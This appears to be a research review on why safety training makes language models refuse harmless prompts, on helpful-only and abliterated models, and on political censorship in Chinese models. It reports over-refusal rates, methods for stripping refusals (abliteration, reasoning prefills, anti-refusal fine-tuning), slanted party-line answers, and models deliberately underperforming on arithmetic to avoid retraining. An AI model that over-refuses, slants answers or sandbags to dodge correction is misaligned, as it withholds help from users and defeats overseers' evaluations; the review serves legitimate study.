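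That figure varies widely between tests. Qwen2.5-7B refused 13% of the prompts in OKTest and 66% of those in OR-Bench, although both sets consist of harmless prompts, written by language models around alarming words. The choice of prompts also strongly affects refusal rates on political questions.

Training made refusals more likely even for prompts with nothing alarming in them. Lu and colleagues measured the total probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to a list of stock refusals during training. For a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the total reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. The model would normally still have answered, but the researchers argue that a small change to the prompt or the sampling could then produce a refusal.

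### Why refusals spread to similar prompts

Training on one prompt changes weights that the model also uses for every other prompt. Lu and colleagues analyse this with learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's output on another. If the model trains on prompt x with answer y, the effect on a different prompt x′ is roughly:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

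The left side is the change in the log probability of answering x′ with y. On the right, η is the size of the training step, and −G is the direction the example pushes the model's next-token scores. K measures how much a weight change made for x also moves the scores for x′, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log probability. The researchers apply the formula only to the first token of a reply, which largely determines whether the rest is a refusal. If y is a refusal and K is large, training on x makes the model more likely to refuse x′ too.

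A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a model gives each prompt a refusal score z and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Three prompts, one of them harmful, start with a score of −3, so the model refuses each about 5% of the time. Training on the harmful prompt raises its score by 6. If scores depend linearly on a prompt's features, every other prompt's score rises by 6 times its similarity to the harmful prompt, on a scale where the harmful prompt's similarity to itself is 1.

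| Prompt | Similarity | Score after training | Chance of refusal after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to "terminate" people the user dislikes | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| How to eliminate jobs at a company | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| How a hurricane forms | 0.2 | −1.8 | 14% |

The model has seen no refusal of a question about redundancies, but it now refuses one half the time.

Lu and colleagues estimated the real similarities with 25 prompts of each kind. Harmful prompts and harmless but alarming ones were very similar by this measure and remained so throughout safety training. To test whether this similarity causes over-refusal, the researchers added a training stage before ordinary safety training. This stage, called contrastive refinement, reduces the similarity by pushing apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt.

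With this extra stage, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 29%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 41% to 15%. Safe replies to harmful prompts dropped by only one or two points. None of the OR-Bench prompts were in the contrastive data, so the models hadn't just memorised which prompts to answer. However, Llama-3-8B's score on a set of science questions also fell, from 45% to 39%. The results are still fairly good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers changed the similarity and the refusals changed as predicted.

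### Why correct labels don't solve it

A simpler remedy is to add harmless prompts that sound alarming, paired with helpful answers, to the safety data. Lu and colleagues tried this with prompts from XSTest, another set of this kind. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 47%, but Llama-3-8B's stayed at 41%. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 26% of the XSTest prompts, even though this test overlapped with its training data.

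Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, investigated why this happens. They fine-tuned three safety-trained models on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers, and 100 harmless prompts that sounded alarming, also with answers, so every example taught the right behaviour. The results on the harder part of OR-Bench were mixed.

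| Model | Refused before | After training on correct examples | With Chen and colleagues' remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 37.8% | 41.9% | 29.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 73.5% | 34.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 80.0% | 41.0% | 27.0% |

Correct examples more than halved refusals in one Llama model and nearly halved them in the other, so they are worth having. But all three models still refused at least a third of the prompts, and Gemma refused slightly more than before.

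The proposed explanation is that gradients, the weight adjustments computed from each training example, have a larger combined effect when they point in similar directions. In Llama-2-7B, the gradients from harmful prompts did so, probably because refusals are so repetitive, while those from harmless but alarming prompts were more scattered. Ten gradients of length 1 in the same direction add up to a length of 10, whereas ten at right angles to one another add up to only √10, or about 3.2. A hundred varied helpful answers may therefore have a much smaller combined effect on the weights than a hundred near-identical refusals.

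The researchers also calculated two gradients for a harmless but alarming prompt, one for giving the correct answer and another for refusing. The gradients from harmful prompts were closer in direction to the refusal gradient. Learning to refuse harmful requests therefore pushed the model towards refusing harmless but alarming ones too, although no training example showed it refusing them.

Their remedy finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes them from the gradients of the harmless but alarming prompts, so training replaces each such gradient g with g − Pg, where P projects onto the ten directions. A contrastive loss also separates the two kinds of prompt inside the model. Used alone, the gradient step cut Llama-2-7B's refusals from 34.0% to 28.1%. This result supports the explanation only indirectly, because the method edits the gradients of the harmless prompts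 and leaves the harmful gradients unchanged.

An ethical fine-tuning dataset could contain as many answers to political questions as refusals of harmful requests and still make a model refuse more political questions, if the refusals are similar to one another and the answers are varied.

### Training on the reasons alone

Kim and Kim asked which part of a refusal causes the spread. Most refusals in public safety datasets combine a statement such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that" with a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. The researchers rewrote the same 256 refusals in three versions: the statement only, the rationale only, and the statement followed by the rationale. They mixed each version with the same ordinary examples and fine-tuned four base models on each mixture, using identical settings. The harmful requests were the same in every version, so any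 difference between models fine-tuned from the same base should come from the refusals.

They then tested the models on harmful requests and on the harmless but alarming prompts in XSTest and OKTest. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Base model | Statement only | Rationale only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 35% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 24% | 48% |
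| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 32% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 29% | 53% |

Training on the rationale alone produced the fewest false refusals in every model and hardly weakened safety. Models trained this way complied with 0% to 6% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the test, compared with 0% to 5% for the other versions. They resisted jailbreaks about as well as models trained on both parts. Kim and Kim report no repeated training runs, but they found the same pattern in four other models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

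The improvement came from removing the statement. The last column shows that when the researchers added reasons to the statement, false refusals rose by 3 to 6 points in three models and fell by 5 in the fourth, so it is unclear whether reasons make a model more discerning.

Reasons made more difference when the training data contained more safety examples. With 2,048 examples instead of 256, the Llama model refused 82% of the harmless prompts when trained on refusal statements alone, 66% when trained on statements with reasons, and 34% when trained on reasons alone. For Qwen, the rates were 81%, 63% and 44%. Mistral and Gemma also refused slightly less when trained on statements with reasons than on statements alone. In a large dataset, adding reasons to refusal statements therefore seems to prevent some refusals of harmless prompts, but leaving out the statements prevents many more.

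Reasons that named the forbidden act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") reduced false refusals by 9 to 15 points more than reasons that referred only to "this kind of behavior". However, models trained with the specific reasons complied with up to 8% of harmful requests, compared with up to 5% for the vague version. A model that learns what is wrong with counterfeiting is presumably less likely to refuse other questions about money.

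The reasons in the examples appeal to the law, physical danger and damage to one's reputation at least as often as to ethics. The experiment therefore tests whether explaining refusals changes how far they extend to other questions, but not whether moral explanations work better than practical ones.

### The problem with a fixed opening

Several of Kim and Kim's follow-up tests suggest that the meaning of the refusal statement matters less than its repetition and position. Moving the statement from the beginning of the answer to the end cut false refusals by 7 to 16 points. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons raised false refusals in all four models. In Llama, the rate rose from 35% to 55%, nearly as high as with an apology. The phrase isn't a refusal, but the model could learn that a warning follows it.

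Answer length doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers kept only the first sentence of each rationale, the answers were about as long as the bare statements, but false refusals were still about as common as with full rationales.

The entropy of the first token is more direct evidence. It measures how uncertain the model is about that token, with 0 meaning complete certainty. On harmful prompts, Llama's average was 0.04 after training on both parts and 1.11 after training on reasons alone. With the stock statement, a refusal was almost certain before the model wrote anything. A study by He and colleagues found the opposite effect with another fixed opening: answers in the form of numbered lists made a model comply more.

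In another test, Kim and Kim trained on reasons alone, except that about 51 answers to requests containing one chosen word also began with a refusal statement. When the word was "steal", Llama's compliance with harmless prompts containing it fell from 64% to 52%. For "shoot", it fell from 88% to 72%. Llama's compliance with prompts about money fell from 60% to 42% whichever of the other four words they chose, which doesn't quite fit the researchers' claim that prompts without the chosen word were largely unaffected. With only 50 prompts per word, the smaller changes are uncertain.

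If the same thing happens with political words, a few dozen stock refusals of harmful requests about Taiwan could make a model more likely to refuse any question containing the word "Taiwan". A developer could cause this unintentionally by training the model to refuse requests to plan a cyberattack on Taiwan's power grid. The model might then also refuse questions about the island's election results.

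The false refusal rates in this experiment are high partly because the judge was strict. It counted any reply that contained a disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if the rest answered the question. For example, when a user asked how to shoot a goal in football, the model said that it had no physical abilities and then offered tips, and the judge counted this as a refusal. Under a looser judge, the Llama model trained on reasons alone complied with 81% of the XSTest prompts, not 71%. Kim and Kim don't give the looser figures for the models trained with a refusal statement. Some of the gap between the versions could therefore come from how often they add disclaimers, which matter less to a user than a missing answer.

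The results also make it more plausible that the stock wording of the non-moral refusals contributed to the Catholic experiment's results, although the Catholic model still refused few of the control prompts. The explained rules in Li and colleagues' model specs differ because the explanations were in documents about the model, not in its refusals.

### Writing out the reasoning

Training answers can also work through what a request might mean. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 16,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. One model wrote the prompts and revised them to sound worse while remaining harmless, and a second tried to judge whether they were unsafe. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a separate pool refused it and a final check found it harmless.

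The training answers first distinguish safe and unsafe readings of the request, then answer the safe one in detail, explain the concern about the unsafe one, and end with a caution. A second version, for reasoning models, puts a long chain of thought written by DeepSeek-R1 before the answer.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on about 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. These are the results for Llama-3-8B. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and the other two tests contain harmless ones.

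| Training data | Acceptable replies, AdvBench | Acceptable replies, OR-Bench (hard) | Acceptable replies, FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 100% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| General instructions and FalseReject | 100% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| General reasoning | 17.1% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| General reasoning and FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row fits the earlier finding that harmless data can leave a model too compliant. After training on general reasoning problems, the model answered nearly every harmless prompt but handled only 17.1% of the harmful ones safely. Adding FalseReject corrected this excessive compliance, even though the dataset contains only harmless prompts and its answers avoid direct refusals.

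The perfect scores in the last row don't show that the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues sort replies into refusals, full answers, and partial answers that engage with the request but leave out anything dangerous. They accept a partial answer for both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that gave the same careful, two-sided reply to every prompt would score 100% on all three tests. The training answers teach this kind of reply.

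The comparison also can't show that the written reasoning caused the improvement, because the models without FalseReject were not trained on its prompts either. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, the researchers would have to train another model on the same prompts with short, direct answers. Kim and Kim asked their models to think step by step at test time, and this had little effect on false refusals.

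On political questions, this kind of training could replace refusals with hedging. If a user asks how activists organised an illegal strike, the model might explain the history and then advise the user to consult a lawyer before organising one, which is far better than a refusal. But if a user asks whether a government jailed a dissident unjustly, the model might hedge with several paragraphs on different perspectives and leave out what happened at the trial, which would slant the answer.

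### Are political questions like alarming ones?

None of these experiments reports a separate result for political prompts. FalseReject probably includes some political prompts, because it takes its 44 categories from SORRY-Bench, which has a category for promoting political beliefs. But its main results combine all the categories. Kim and Kim don't report political prompts separately in their XSTest or OKTest results either.

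Learning dynamics predicts that refusals will spread to a political question if the model processes it much as it processes the harmful requests in its training data. A question about how soldiers carried out a massacre shares words and subject matter with requests for help with violence, so ordinary safety training might well teach the model to refuse it. "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" has no such overlap, and a model that refuses it has more likely learned to do so from examples about Chinese politics. Researchers could check this by applying Lu and colleagues' similarity measure to Pan and Xu's questions.

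López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful political requests, and it also refused many harmless ones until they added matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests to its training. The close matching may have been important, because Chen and colleagues found that correct examples left much of the over-refusal in place.

Safety tests can also encourage political caution directly. Lu and colleagues used five tests to measure harmfulness. One of them, I-Controversial, covers controversial topics, and its score is the share of replies that a classifier judges safe. A refusal would normally count as safe, so a developer who selects models by such scores may not notice if the models stop discussing a controversy altogether.

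DeepSeek's models are the best evidence that a model can refuse political questions often but rarely refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. Of the 29 models that Zhang and colleagues tested on FalseReject, DeepSeek-R1 fully complied most often, with 87.5% of the prompts, while GPT-4.5 complied with fewer than half. But on Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics, DeepSeek refused far more often than GPT-4o. The two studies used different model versions and languages, and FalseReject contains only prompts that some model had already refused. Even so, a general tendency to refuse anything that sounds dangerous can't explain DeepSeek's political refusals, since DeepSeek has less of that tendency than its American rivals. Training a model to answer questions about killing Python processes may therefore have no effect on its refusals of questions about Liu Xiaobo.

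## Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the effect on political censorship

If political refusals come from the same habit as the over-refusal that safety training causes, training a model to comply with harmful requests should also make it more likely to answer questions about Tiananmen Square or Liu Xiaobo. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, provides the most direct evidence on this. Two Chinese models refused fewer political questions after training that had nothing to do with politics. However, other Chinese models that had lost most or all of their refusals still often gave the Communist Party's version of events.

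### Why researchers want a model that doesn't refuse

Developers train most chat models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful-only model learns to comply with every request, even harmful or unethical ones. Researchers use such models mainly to find out what a model could do if someone misused it. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack during a test, the testers can't tell whether it could have helped.

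Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a political example, a test of whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused the tasks, so Anthropic could measure the model's capability only with the helpful-only version, which fell well short of running a campaign by itself.

Researchers may also want helpful-only models for training new models with different values, because an ordinary model might resist the work. Companies mostly keep helpful-only models to themselves, so Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, released helpful-only versions of several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They suggest using these models to write harmful examples for training safety filters, and as a baseline for judging whether a safety-trained model has failed.

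On 100 harmful requests, the original Qwen3-32B refused 89% and the Jinx version refused none. The Jinx version lost some ability, and its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 66.9% to 62.6%. Zhao and Dong call their recipe relatively simple but don't describe it, so nobody outside the project can check whether the training data included political questions.

### What existing models do with questions about China

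The helpful-only study tested Jinx-Qwen3-32B and three Claude models (Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4) that Anthropic had made helpful-only. It also tested a copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B altered by abliteration, which means editing the model's weights to remove the refusal direction, the internal pattern linked to refusing, rather than training the model on examples.

In a reply to a reader of their online post, one of the researchers gave censorship rates for these models on questions sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. A reply counted as censored if the model refused or if it answered in the party's framing. The researcher gave the total and the share with party framing, so subtracting one from the other gives the refusals. These are the rates when the models reasoned before answering:

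| Model | Refused | Slanted answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, original | 21.0% | 72.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, abliterated | 0% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Jinx-Qwen3-32B | 5.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, helpful-only | 0% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, helpful-only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, helpful-only | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In Qwen3.5, abliteration removed every refusal, but the total censorship rate rose slightly, from 93.5% to 96.5%. The Qwen rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with about 200 replies per model. If so, the drop in refusals is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise in total censorship could be.

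With reasoning, the original model answered 79% of the questions and gave slanted answers to 72.5%, so about 92% of its answers were slanted. If the abliterated model had answered every question with the same share of slant, its rate would have been 92%. The actual rate was 96.5%. Without reasoning, the same calculation predicts 99%, and the actual rate was 91.5%. The errors go in opposite directions, so abliteration seems to have made the model answer everything while leaving the content of its answers much the same.

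Jinx's results are harder to interpret because the researcher's reply gave no figures for the original Qwen3-32B. Jinx gave far fewer slanted answers than either version of Qwen3.5, but it is based on an older model, and newer Qwen models tend to slant their answers more. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that both Jinx and the abliterated model often downplayed human rights concerns and criticism of China, especially when the prompt was in Chinese.

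The slant rates also depend on how strictly the judge defines party framing. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) compared a Gemini judge with a human rater on 96 replies. Gemini marked 43 of them as evasive in the party's favour, and the human agreed on only 14. By contrast, the judge used by Yang and colleagues missed more than half of the slanted answers. A biased judge would probably affect the original and abliterated versions of Qwen3.5 similarly, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate.

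Alibaba's own releases show a similar pattern, although nobody abliterated them. When Frank asked several Qwen models 16 accusatory or provocative questions about China in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused four. Two small Qwen3.5 models refused none, but their answers got the worst possible score for slant. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the larger Qwen3.5 model's 21% refusal rate, because a model that refuses none of 16 questions could have a true refusal rate of about 19%.

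The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 was more willing than the original to express unorthodox political views. Counting refusals would not reveal this change unless the original had declined to give a view. The helpful-only model's 6.7% rate of slanted answers about China is weaker evidence of a change because, as the researcher warned, the confidence interval includes zero.

### Anti-refusal training in English

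The developers of the existing models haven't published their training methods, so the researchers couldn't tell from those models what caused these differences. They therefore trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and added maths problems to preserve the models' general abilities. The training was entirely in English, and this version of it included no examples meant to reduce political censorship.

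Both Qwen models then refused fewer questions on subjects sensitive to the party, even when the questions were in Chinese. In some cases they also gave fewer slanted answers. The researchers' post does not report how large these changes were.

The trained models also complied with harmful requests translated into Chinese, so the spread from English to Chinese went beyond politics. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, offers a possible reason. In Qwen2.5-14B, a refusal direction extracted from one language generally also controlled refusals in other languages, as long as the model's safety training worked at least partly in the first language. Directions from languages in which the safety training barely worked had no reliable effect in any language. Qwen presumably refuses harmful requests well in both English and Chinese, so English training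 could change something the model uses to refuse in both. Ivanova tested refusals of harmful requests, though, and political refusals may not transfer in the same way.

A drop in refusals in Chinese may also overstate the improvement, because Liu and colleagues found deflection in Chinese-language replies. The helpful-only study's censorship measure would detect a reply that repeated the party line but might miss one that only changed the subject.

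The most obvious explanation for the spread is that the models learned to comply with requests in general, but they might also have picked up habits from the model that wrote their training answers. In a side experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same harmful prompts with answers from three different models. The source of the answers affected how much emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after narrow training) appeared. It might affect political answers as well, particularly if the model that wrote the training answers was less censored than Qwen. One of the researchers doubted that some other Qwen models had picked up their political habits from a helpful-only Claude, because hidden transfer seems to happen mostly between models that share a base. However, a model can learn to imitate a frank, detailed style from a model with a different base.

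### What the harmless control showed

To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the changes, the researchers repeated the supervised stage but replaced the examples of harmful compliance with the same amount of harmless data. The resulting models still rarely complied with harmful requests and didn't become egregiously misaligned. The examples of harmful compliance therefore seem to have caused the rise in compliance with harmful requests.

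This differs from the experiments by Qi and colleagues and by He and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on everyday instructions or school maths substantially weakened refusals of harmful requests. The models and data were different, so both results can be right. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that when Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were fine-tuned on harmless data translated into nine languages, the effect on safety depended heavily on both the training language and the test language. In some settings, compliance with unsafe prompts rose fourfold. A control that looks harmless in English might therefore still weaken refusals in Chinese.

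A larger gap is that the findings reported for the control concern harmful compliance and misalignment, not questions about China. They support the claim that anti-refusal data weaken harm refusals, but they don't show that these data, rather than fine-tuning in general, reduced political refusals. A reader of the post suggested that any fine-tuning might make Qwen answer such questions and so reveal its slanted answers. One of the researchers replied that different kinds of training probably shift this behaviour by different amounts, depending on how prominent it is in the data. The control also covered only the supervised stage, so it can't rule out a general effect of the reinforcement learning that followed.

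The researchers also trained some base models only on harmless maths conversations. These models learned to follow instructions on other subjects, but some often refused harmful requests, even though their fine-tuning data contained no refusals. This agrees with 1a3orn's point that a base model can pick up refusals along with the rest of the chatbot character. Training a base model to comply with harmful requests often produced more emergent misalignment than training a finished chat model to do so.

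### Adding a written character

The anti-refusal models had learned to comply, but they did not consistently behave like helpful-only models. When a user asked about a harmful answer the model had just given, it very often expressed regret. The models also tended to agree with users who described delusions, and they often kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse. The existing helpful-only models had many of the same faults, which suggests that their training had disabled their refusals without giving them a stable character.

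The researchers then wrote a constitution describing how a helpful-only model should behave. In one version, they added conversations about the constitution to both the supervised stage and the reinforcement learning stage, and a judge model rewarded replies that followed it. In a second version, they also, between the two stages, fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

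Compared with the anti-refusal models, both versions showed less emergent misalignment, expressed less regret and were better at obeying an instruction to refuse harmful requests. They still complied with most harmful requests when they had no such instruction. The Qwen versions also censored less.

That last improvement is weak evidence about whether character training spreads to politics, because the constitution included a principle against censorship and the training data included examples of answering the kind of question used in the test. The researchers acknowledge that they had to specify that the model should avoid censorship and obey instructions to refuse, and that such behaviours "do not come 'for free'" from a simple description of a helpful-only model. Even with the explicit principle, some censorship remained in their Qwen models.

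The clearest evidence of spread therefore comes from the plain anti-refusal models, although the constitutional versions had better results. A researcher could test what the character contributes by removing the censorship principle and its examples from the constitution, retraining the model and asking it the same questions about China. If the model still censored less than the anti-refusal version, the coherent character would be a likely cause. This test would also be closer to ordinary ethical fine-tuning, where the documents describe general values and don't mention Tiananmen.

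The two constitutional versions of Haiku reasoned differently. In the version trained only on conversations, the written reasoning often cited the constitution and included the phrase "no reason to refuse". The version trained on documents as well almost never mentioned the constitution, though its behavior was consistent with it. If this pattern holds for political questions, researchers couldn't rely on a model's written reasoning to tell whether a document about values had influenced an answer.

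Training on the documents also had the unwanted effect of making models more likely to deliberately do badly on arithmetic when they read that a good score would lead to retraining. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that training a model on a constitution that forbids harm slowed later anti-refusal training but didn't prevent it.

The training also changed the models' manner. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, many helpful-only models answered the question without offering sympathy, whereas ordinary models almost always offered some. A system prompt that asked for compassion restored some of this sympathy. The researchers also looked for hidden distress in the Qwen models' internal activity. Signals linked to guilt and desperation were stronger during harmful answers than during harmless ones, but generally remained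 weaker than signals linked to calm. The training changed many behaviours besides political refusals, so the changes probably did not all come from a single switch that controls refusals.

### How closely the two kinds of refusal are linked

Jinx refused none of Zhao and Dong's 100 harmful requests but still refused about 5% of the questions about China, or 6% without reasoning. If both kinds of refusal depended entirely on one mechanism, removing harm refusals this thoroughly should have removed the political ones too. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests but refused none of the questions about China. This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, because models from outside China rarely refuse such questions anyway.

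Frank tried removing the internal pattern associated with harm refusals from Qwen3-8B and then asked the model about Tiananmen. In a breakdown of 48 replies, 35% were still refusals, 23% acknowledged the subject and then steered away from it, and none were fully accurate, although Frank says the edit removes political censorship. The breakdown appears to combine weak and strong versions of the edit, so some of the refusals may come from edits too weak to work. Frank also found that the internal patterns for political sensitivity and for harm were nearly unrelated in four of five models.

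Together with the drop in the trained Qwen models, these results suggest that refusals of harmful requests and of political questions are partly linked. A model can distinguish political subjects from dangerous ones but still rely on some of the same learned behaviour to refuse both. Training that weakens this shared behaviour would reduce both kinds of refusal, but any political refusals that the developer trained separately could survive. This would also fit DeepSeek's little over-refusal and many political refusals.

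Anti-refusal training directly discourages refusals, but not slanted answers. It rewards the model for doing what the user asks, and a fluent account of Tiananmen in the party's framing looks like compliance. Unless the judge also checks the facts, such an answer can earn the same reward as an accurate one. The training examples are about harmful requests, so they don't supply the missing facts either. The decline in slanted answers in some of the trained Qwen models is therefore more surprising than their persistence in others. One possible reason for the decline is that the models carried the direct, detailed style of the training answers over to history. Comparing a model trained on blunt answers with one trained on evasive answers to the same harmless questions would test this without harmful data.

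## Training aimed at political refusals themselves

Anti-refusal training changes a model's political answers only as a side effect. Two American companies have instead trained DeepSeek's R1 directly on the questions it avoids, which removes most of the evasion but doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Researchers have also trained Chinese models to be honest, using data unrelated to Chinese politics. Their experiment is the better test of whether a general virtue carries over to political subjects.

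### Perplexity's version of R1

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released a retrained copy of R1 called R1 1776. Its model card, *R1 1776*, gives the aim as removing Chinese Communist Party censorship while keeping R1's ability to reason. The card describes the tests but not the training. According to the news summary *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts listed about 300 topics censored in China, and the team built a multilingual classifier to detect text about them. The classifier identified 40,000 sensitive prompts, and Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on curated questions and answers.

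Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 prompts in several languages. Human raters and judge models estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or sanitise its answer. The company describes the model as fully "uncensored" and reports that it matched the original on tests of maths and reasoning. Perplexity ran these tests on its own product, and the prompts used to test for evasion covered the kind of subject it had just trained the model to discuss.

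Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) independently measured R1's censorship in *R1dacted*. They started from articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet, sorted the subjects into 96 categories, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped any prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 prompts in English.

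The safety filter matters because it keeps harmful requests out of the training. The researchers had first looked at a public set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them, because a large share asked for something harmful. Training a model to answer the whole set would remove its harm refusals along with the political ones.

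R1 answered 97.3% of the 10,030 prompts with a stock statement in China's favour and refused the other 2.7% outright. When a user asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and looked forward to reunification. R1 1776 gave no stock statements or refusals on the same prompts, so Perplexity's training mostly removed slanted answers rather than refusals.

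The result of zero out of 10,030 covers only recognisable kinds of censorship, so a reply that discussed Taiwan at length but left out an important fact would pass.

### Open answers and accurate answers

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it left the reasoning blank on these prompts. Naseh and colleagues started the reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", and repeated this if the first attempt failed. R1 then reasoned and gave a full answer to 97.86% of the prompts without any change to its weights, so it could evidently discuss most of these subjects before Perplexity trained it. *Refusal Steering* (2025) also removes political refusals without retraining, by intervening while the model runs.

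However, Qiu and colleagues found that R1's final answers sometimes omitted or diluted sensitive material that appeared in its reasoning. This was most common when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or used language about mobilising people. Some of the 97.86% may therefore be slanted in a less obvious way.

Naseh and colleagues also compared the two ways of getting R1 to answer prompts it refuses. They used two judge models to pick the more factual answer to each of 600 of the prompts. They also used a judge to pick the answer closer to o3-mini-high's.

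| Measure | R1 with its reasoning started for it | R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|
| Censored replies out of 10,030 | 215 | 0 |
| Judged more accurate by GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| Judged more accurate by o3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Judged closer to o3-mini-high's answer | 69.8% | 30.2% |

With 600 comparisons, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so even the smallest of these preferences is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers suggest that Perplexity's training made the model less factual. In the example they give, R1 1776 describes the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989 and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. According to GPT-4.1, he wasn't a student leader, and he signed the manifesto but didn't write it.

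That mistake would make sense if the training had taught the model what an answer about a Chinese dissident usually contains. The model might then fill in the usual biography for someone it had less information about. One example can't establish this. The comparison also doesn't show how often either model was wrong, and all the judges and the reference model come from OpenAI, so they may share style preferences. Still, the mistake is a good reason to check facts after any training that makes a model answer more freely.

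### How few examples it takes to add censorship

DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples made with R1, a process called distillation. These models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts. Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 censored. But a drop this large suggests that the examples contained very little about Chinese politics.

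To find out how much would have been enough, Naseh and colleagues added up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each mixture and asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan.

| Examples added to the 1,000 | Replies censored |
|---|---|
| 10 stock statements, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| 10 stock statements, spread over subtopics | 84.5% |
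| 10 identical refusals | 98.5% |
| 30 stock statements, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Ten examples make up about 1% of the training data. The identical refusals worked best, which agrees with Kim and Kim's finding that refusals spread further when they all open with the same sentence than when their wording varies.

As the number of censored examples rose, the model also censored more answers on other Chinese subjects. It became more likely to answer science questions without reasoning first, apparently because it had learned from R1's answers to leave the reasoning blank. Its scores on maths and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both changes.

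Qwen may have been easy to teach, though. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless text. The match carried over to every kind of prompt except those on sensitive Chinese subjects. The same procedure on a pair of Llama-2 models left no such gap. Qwen2.5's behaviour on these subjects therefore seems to come from the training Alibaba did after the base version, although the paper does not call it deliberate. If so, the ten Taiwan examples could have strengthened an existing habit instead of creating one. Repeating the Taiwan experiment on a Llama model would show how much of the 82% to 98.5% depends on that habit.

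Either way, the result is a warning for anyone who fine-tunes a model on stories or moral advice and then measures its political refusals. Researchers usually have another model write such data. If that model is Chinese and ten of the thousand answers it writes evade a question about Taiwan, those ten could outweigh any effect of the ethics or the stories.

### What compression brought back

Companies often compress a model to save memory and money, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, for example with 8 bits instead of 16. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that this could undo much of Perplexity's work. The paper tested R1-1776-70B, a smaller member of the family built on Llama. The 8-bit version refused ten clusters of topics, while the 16-bit version refused none. Asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989,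 the 16-bit version described the protests and the crackdown, but the 8-bit version left its reasoning blank and apologised.

To find refused topics without a fixed list of questions, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and let the model continue. They then fed each topic it listed back in to find related ones. To check a topic, they had the model write six requests about it and attempt them, and they counted the topic as refused if at least half failed. Asking DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model directly what it wouldn't discuss had not revealed the Chinese political topics.

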